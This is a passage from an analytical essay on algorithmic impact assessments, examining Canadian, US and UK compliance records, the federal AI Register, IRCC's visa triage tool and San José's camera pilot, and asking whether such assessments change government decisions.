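The gap that Bamberger and Mulligan found between the State Department's thin privacy assessment and Homeland Security's much longer one fits this explanation, and the gap was not limited to one technology. In written testimony to the Senate, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security (CDT 2008). Length does not prove quality, but it is hard to examine a complicated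 records system in a page. CDT could question the State Department, as a forum would, but could not make it answer. In May 2007 the group wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice to complain about the passport assessment and never received a reply.

Bamberger and Mulligan point to outside oversight and interest groups, as well as the agencies' own staff and culture. Because they compare only two agencies, they cannot show which of these factors mattered most. Homeland Security's advantages also did not guarantee compliance. EPIC, a privacy group that has tried to force agencies to carry out assessments, lists the department in its *APA Comments* among those with repeated failures.

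Outsiders can sometimes apply the pressure themselves. When Germany planned a contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic, an interest group published its own data protection assessment, and scientists wrote a critical open letter. Moss and colleagues report that the public health authority changed the app's approach to data after the outcry. The law had provided a format for the criticism, but the authority changed course because of the public reaction.

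Selbst's remedy is to write minimum standards for results into the law, along with a list of the harms that assessors must consider. Organisations could then decide how to do better than the minimum, but they could not redefine the goal. But some would do only the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent.

Selbst also wants open-ended questions. On Canada's form, the builders of a hiring program could answer "yes" to using personal data and "no" to using several sources without revealing whether the personal data made the program more discriminatory or whether they had any choice of source. An open question would ask them to describe their data, justify the choice and predict its effects. People who took the question seriously would give more useful answers, but the pasted explanations in the Employment Insurance assessment show how easily others could evade it.

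### Whether an assessment can legitimise a bad system

Box-ticking can be worse than a waste of time, because it gives an agency a complete set of documents to point to when someone asks whether its system should exist at all. A satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), which Selbst discusses, describes an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food. The paper applies several audit frameworks and verifies that the algorithm is fair, accountable and transparent. Auditors who check only whether the algorithm selects people without bias will never object to its purpose.

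A false match by a facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest, but an accurate system can also discourage people from attending a protest. Moss and colleagues call this the "specification dilemma", because a system can cause harm both when it fails and when it works as intended. If an assessment measures only accuracy, the recommendation would be a more accurate system, which might make the surveillance more effective. Requiring assessments also carries a political risk, because legislators may have only one chance to pass a law, and if they use it to require paperwork, they may not pass anything stronger later.

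Defenders reply first that assessments make builders think about harm while changes are still easy to make. Selbst expects this to work only in organisations that feel a social obligation, so it is a weak answer for the organisations that worry critics most. Even well-meaning builders may miss some harms. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Christian Sandvig, who studies how to audit algorithms, told Canadian parliamentarians that a large share of algorithmic harms may be impossible to foresee and that many scandals involved outcomes nobody would have wanted.

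A written record is more useful against unforeseen harm. If builders document what they chose and why, investigators can return to those choices when something goes wrong. Without that record, they may be unable to tell which of many design decisions caused the problem. The record can help without predicting the harm, but only if it is honest and reaches someone who can act on it.

Selbst puts the most weight on what regulators could learn. They often don't know which design choices lead to which harms, and Selbst writes that a law made without that knowledge would be "operating partly in the dark". This benefit doesn't require every company to comply, because once regulators have enough good assessments of similar systems, another one will add little.

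That argument is persuasive only if the good assessments are reasonably representative. Companies with the worst systems have the most reason to write vaguely, so regulators could learn mainly from careful companies. Selbst hopes that the practices of leading companies will spread through imitation and professional norms, but admits that this may be too optimistic.

The case for assessment is strongest when people suspect harm but do not understand its causes. When the harm is already clear and comes from a system doing what its builders intended, another assessment will add little, and a ban or a firm limit makes more sense. Selbst accepts that lawmakers may sometimes need to go straight to stronger rules, and gives facial recognition as an example.

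## Whether assessments are completed and whether they change decisions

Selbst hopes that regulators will learn from assessments, which requires organisations to complete them and answer accurately. Even an accurate assessment may have no effect on the system or the people subject to it. A count of published assessments is evidence only of completion, so accuracy and effect each need separate evidence.

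### Counting published assessments

Canadian departments had until April 2020 to comply with the Directive. In February 2021 the Globe and Mail reported that only one assessment had appeared, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an AIA, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Treasury Board replied that institutions were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow "as more AIAs become available", but did not explain why almost none had been published.

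The number has grown slowly since then. Departments had published 18 by April 2024, according to *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation co-written by the researcher Joanna Redden. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), written for the World Privacy Forum, reported 22 by August.

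The federal Open Government Portal listed at least six more assessments by March 2026. Two came in late 2024, for the border agency's Remote Reporting program and for police transcription software. Three followed in 2025, for inspections of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, facial recognition in the passport program and study permit extensions. The latest, the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), covers a virtual assistant for handling public servants' pay. If departments have not withdrawn any of the earlier ones, the total was at least 28.

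Redden's team had found 303 automated tools in Canadian government by April 2024. Eighteen is about 6 per cent of 303, but that is not a compliance rate because the Directive does not cover every tool. Many play no part in an administrative decision, and others may be exempt because of their age.

The visa tool Chinook shows how hard it can be to tell whether an assessment is missing. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used Chinook since 2018 to summarise applications for officers. Lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the summaries and sent out generic refusals. IRCC says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not an AI system and does not make decisions. Those points alone would not exempt it from the Directive. But Chinook is also older than April 2020, so it would be exempt unless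 IRCC had significantly modified it. An outsider would need to know the tool's history to decide whether it should have had an assessment.

The published total can also understate how many assessments departments have completed. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the rules were unclear about when departments had to release an AIA, and that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance. Before the 2023 changes, a department could have finished an assessment but not yet published it.

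Free software trials are especially easy for outsiders to miss. Brandusescu (2025), in *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, notes that they escape formal procurement rules, as Palantir's gift to New Orleans did, and wants the government to disclose them all, perhaps in a public registry. Even when the Directive covers a trial, people outside government can't check the paperwork if they don't know the trial exists. Brandusescu also proposes making the Directive law and requiring AIAs from every company operating in Canada.

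A 2026 audit in Ontario found that five of 20 approved vendors of AI scribes, which draft notes of medical appointments, had not submitted required threat and privacy assessments. These were not AIAs and fell under a different regime, but the auditors knew how many vendors had to comply, so they could calculate a non-compliance rate of 25%.

### The federal AI Register

In November 2025 Canada's federal government published its first AI Register, a list of AI systems that departments are using or developing. The President of the Treasury Board called the register an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (*Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that departments used 86 per cent of the systems internally.

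Internal software can affect people outside government, so the 57 or so systems that aren't internal may not be the only ones that need an AIA. For example, when an officer uses a program to sort visa applications, the result affects the applicants. Decisions about the government's own staff can need an AIA too. The number of systems that need one could also be lower, because some of the 409 were still early projects that might never go into use.

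The register is not an independent check on the assessments either. The OECD describes it as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves, records requests and answers to parliamentary questions. It could easily miss a system that a department had never disclosed in any of those sources.

In the register study, Das and colleagues also found that departments' entries described technical capabilities and efficiency gains, but included little about where staff use their own judgment, what training they need, or how they handle uncertain results. The researchers argue that this presents AI as reliable equipment, when it may be part of a decision that somebody should be able to contest. They worry that such registers could turn accountability into a show of compliance.

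That is a fair criticism of the register as a public document, but weaker evidence of what departments do, because a department may train its staff thoroughly and not mention it in a short entry. The researchers studied the register, not the AIAs, so they did not measure how many of the 409 systems lack a required assessment or have an inaccurate one.

### Whether the answers are accurate

Outsiders who read a published assessment closely can catch some errors, such as the contradiction in the Employment Insurance assessment. A wrong answer that is consistent with the other answers is much harder to spot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to be prepared to provide documentary evidence on request, but publishing the results does not automatically make that evidence public.

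Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two officials who oversee the questionnaire, spoke to Kaye in 2024 about the quality of the assessments. Deshaies thought they had improved over five years but admitted they were uneven. IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or human rights, had often completed the early ones. Hall said IRCC's assessments had improved as the department involved people from more disciplines. IRCC's systems accounted for nearly half of the assessments published at that point, so an improvement there affects a large share of the total.

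Deshaies and Hall know the assessments well, but they help run the process they are judging. Departments do not have to work with their team, and Deshaies suggested that those that do tend to produce more robust assessments. This may be because the team gives good advice, or because the departments that ask for help are the ones that already take the process seriously.

William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the AIA process, found one disclosure unexpectedly useful. IRCC had assessed a tool that helps process work permit applications from young people and published its analysis of how the tool affected people by gender, age and other characteristics. Lawyers had requested such analyses before, with little success. This one helped them discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how applicants are categorised.

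For lawyers like Tao, IRCC's assessments are the main public source of information about software that affects their clients. The assessments are useful to them even when imperfect, but IRCC did not have to change the tool just because lawyers had learned how it worked.

### Canada's visa triage system

IRCC's assessment of another tool, which sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada, allows a closer look at whether assessment affects design. The Open Government Portal dates the assessment's release to January 2022. According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find some applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse applicants. An officer still checks whether the applicants it finds eligible are admissible to Canada. IRCC says that officers do not see the system's rules or its analysis, which should stop the sorting from influencing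 their judgment.

The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". IRCC reasoned that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. This reasoning is reasonable for refusals but less convincing for delay, because applicants the system does not approve automatically may wait longer than those it does.

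In the visa study, Das and colleagues found that the assessment gave few details about what information the model used, how it defined complexity or how the sorting affected the outcome. This is partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation. IRCC also listed safeguards such as bias testing, audit trails and records of when officers override the system. But it repeatedly noted that many of the related documents were not public, so readers can learn that IRCC tested for bias but can't see what the tests found.

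The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The reviewers praised its transparency and supported IRCC's plan to retrain it every three months. They also recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks, but IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

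IRCC did not change the type of model as an expert had recommended, but it considered the advice and gave a reason for rejecting it, so it would be unfair to call this box-ticking. Applicants might not have been better off with a model that was harder to explain. The more serious limitation is that the reviewers mainly examined the modelling and not how officers make decisions, so their approval is poor evidence that the system has no effect on refusals or waiting times.

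Das and colleagues compared these documents with Reddit posts. In September 2025 they collected about 3,200 posts from five forums on immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the total.

One poster said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because of insufficient funds. The friend had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Another was expecting a baby and wanted their parents there to help. Canada had already refused the parents once, and the poster feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Others did not trust the official estimate to predict their own case, so they compared waiting times to work out when they might hear back.

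The people who wrote these posts would probably find "little to no impact" absurd. But the posts cannot show that the triage system harmed them, because officers make all the refusals and applicants generally cannot tell how the system sorted their case. The researchers do not treat the posts as representative, and they could not recover posts that users or moderators had deleted. The study is better evidence of the gap between impact and harm that Metcalf and colleagues described. IRCC assessed one step, but applicants went through the whole process, including months when they could not plan a job or a family visit.

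### The San José trial

San José, California, changed a system while an assessment was under way. In July 2023 the city council told staff to evaluate whether computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one district. Companies used the images to train their software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

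The city's digital privacy office was already working with a team at Data & Society on an AIA that would let community organisations influence the pilot. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that the team heard from many residents who feared the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles or tents instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also talked about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which no change to the software could fix.

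The assessors heard mainly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people. The sessions were therefore not a survey of San José, or of the people the cameras were most likely to record, but they did identify a serious objection before the city had adopted the technology more widely.

Then the Guardian ran a front-page story about the pilot. The article raised many of the same concerns the residents had raised, but it set off a public backlash. The city stopped trying to detect encampments and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety instead.

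Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit. Their account is more believable because they work on AIAs themselves and had reason to claim the success. The assessment may still have influenced what the city did next, because road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the sessions. But nobody can tell from this one case whether the city would have made the same change with only the assessment or only the article.

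Drawing on this experience, Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors report directly to senior officials, hold open hearings and publish early findings. City staff told them that a public assessment could have addressed some of the Guardian's concerns. Young and Kneese also suggest working with journalists, but recognise that this could damage the close partnership assessors often need to get access to a system. They see a slower timetable as a benefit because it gives city staff time to hear from residents and perhaps change their priorities.

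Supporters can also point to healthcare. *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on a trial with the AI Lab of Britain's National Health Service. The institute concludes that AIAs are useful for entrenching accountability and an important step from principles to practice. It helped run the trial, so this is an informed opinion, but it is not a measurement of whether patients fared better.

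### The missing comparison group

To know what an assessment achieved, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. Neither the visa study nor the San José account has a comparison group of similar systems that went unassessed, so neither can show whether AIAs reduce harm. Comparing thorough assessments with poor ones would not solve this, because a careful department is likely to write a better assessment and to build a better system anyway.

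The public record may also omit the cases in which assessment worked best. If a Canadian department completes an AIA early in the design, sees a serious problem and drops the project, it never has to publish the assessment. Changes to surviving projects are hard to see too, because departments complete the questionnaire twice but have to publish only the final results. If they published both versions, outsiders could see which answers had changed, though not why.

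Canada's scoring rules could in principle allow a fairer comparison. Systems that score just above and just below the line between Levels II and III may be about equally risky but face very different duties. If the stricter duties protect people, systems just above the line should make fewer wrong decisions than those just below it. For now, there are probably too few published assessments near the line to test this, and a department could adjust its answers to stay at Level II. Researchers would also need records of complaints and of cases where staff overruled the system.
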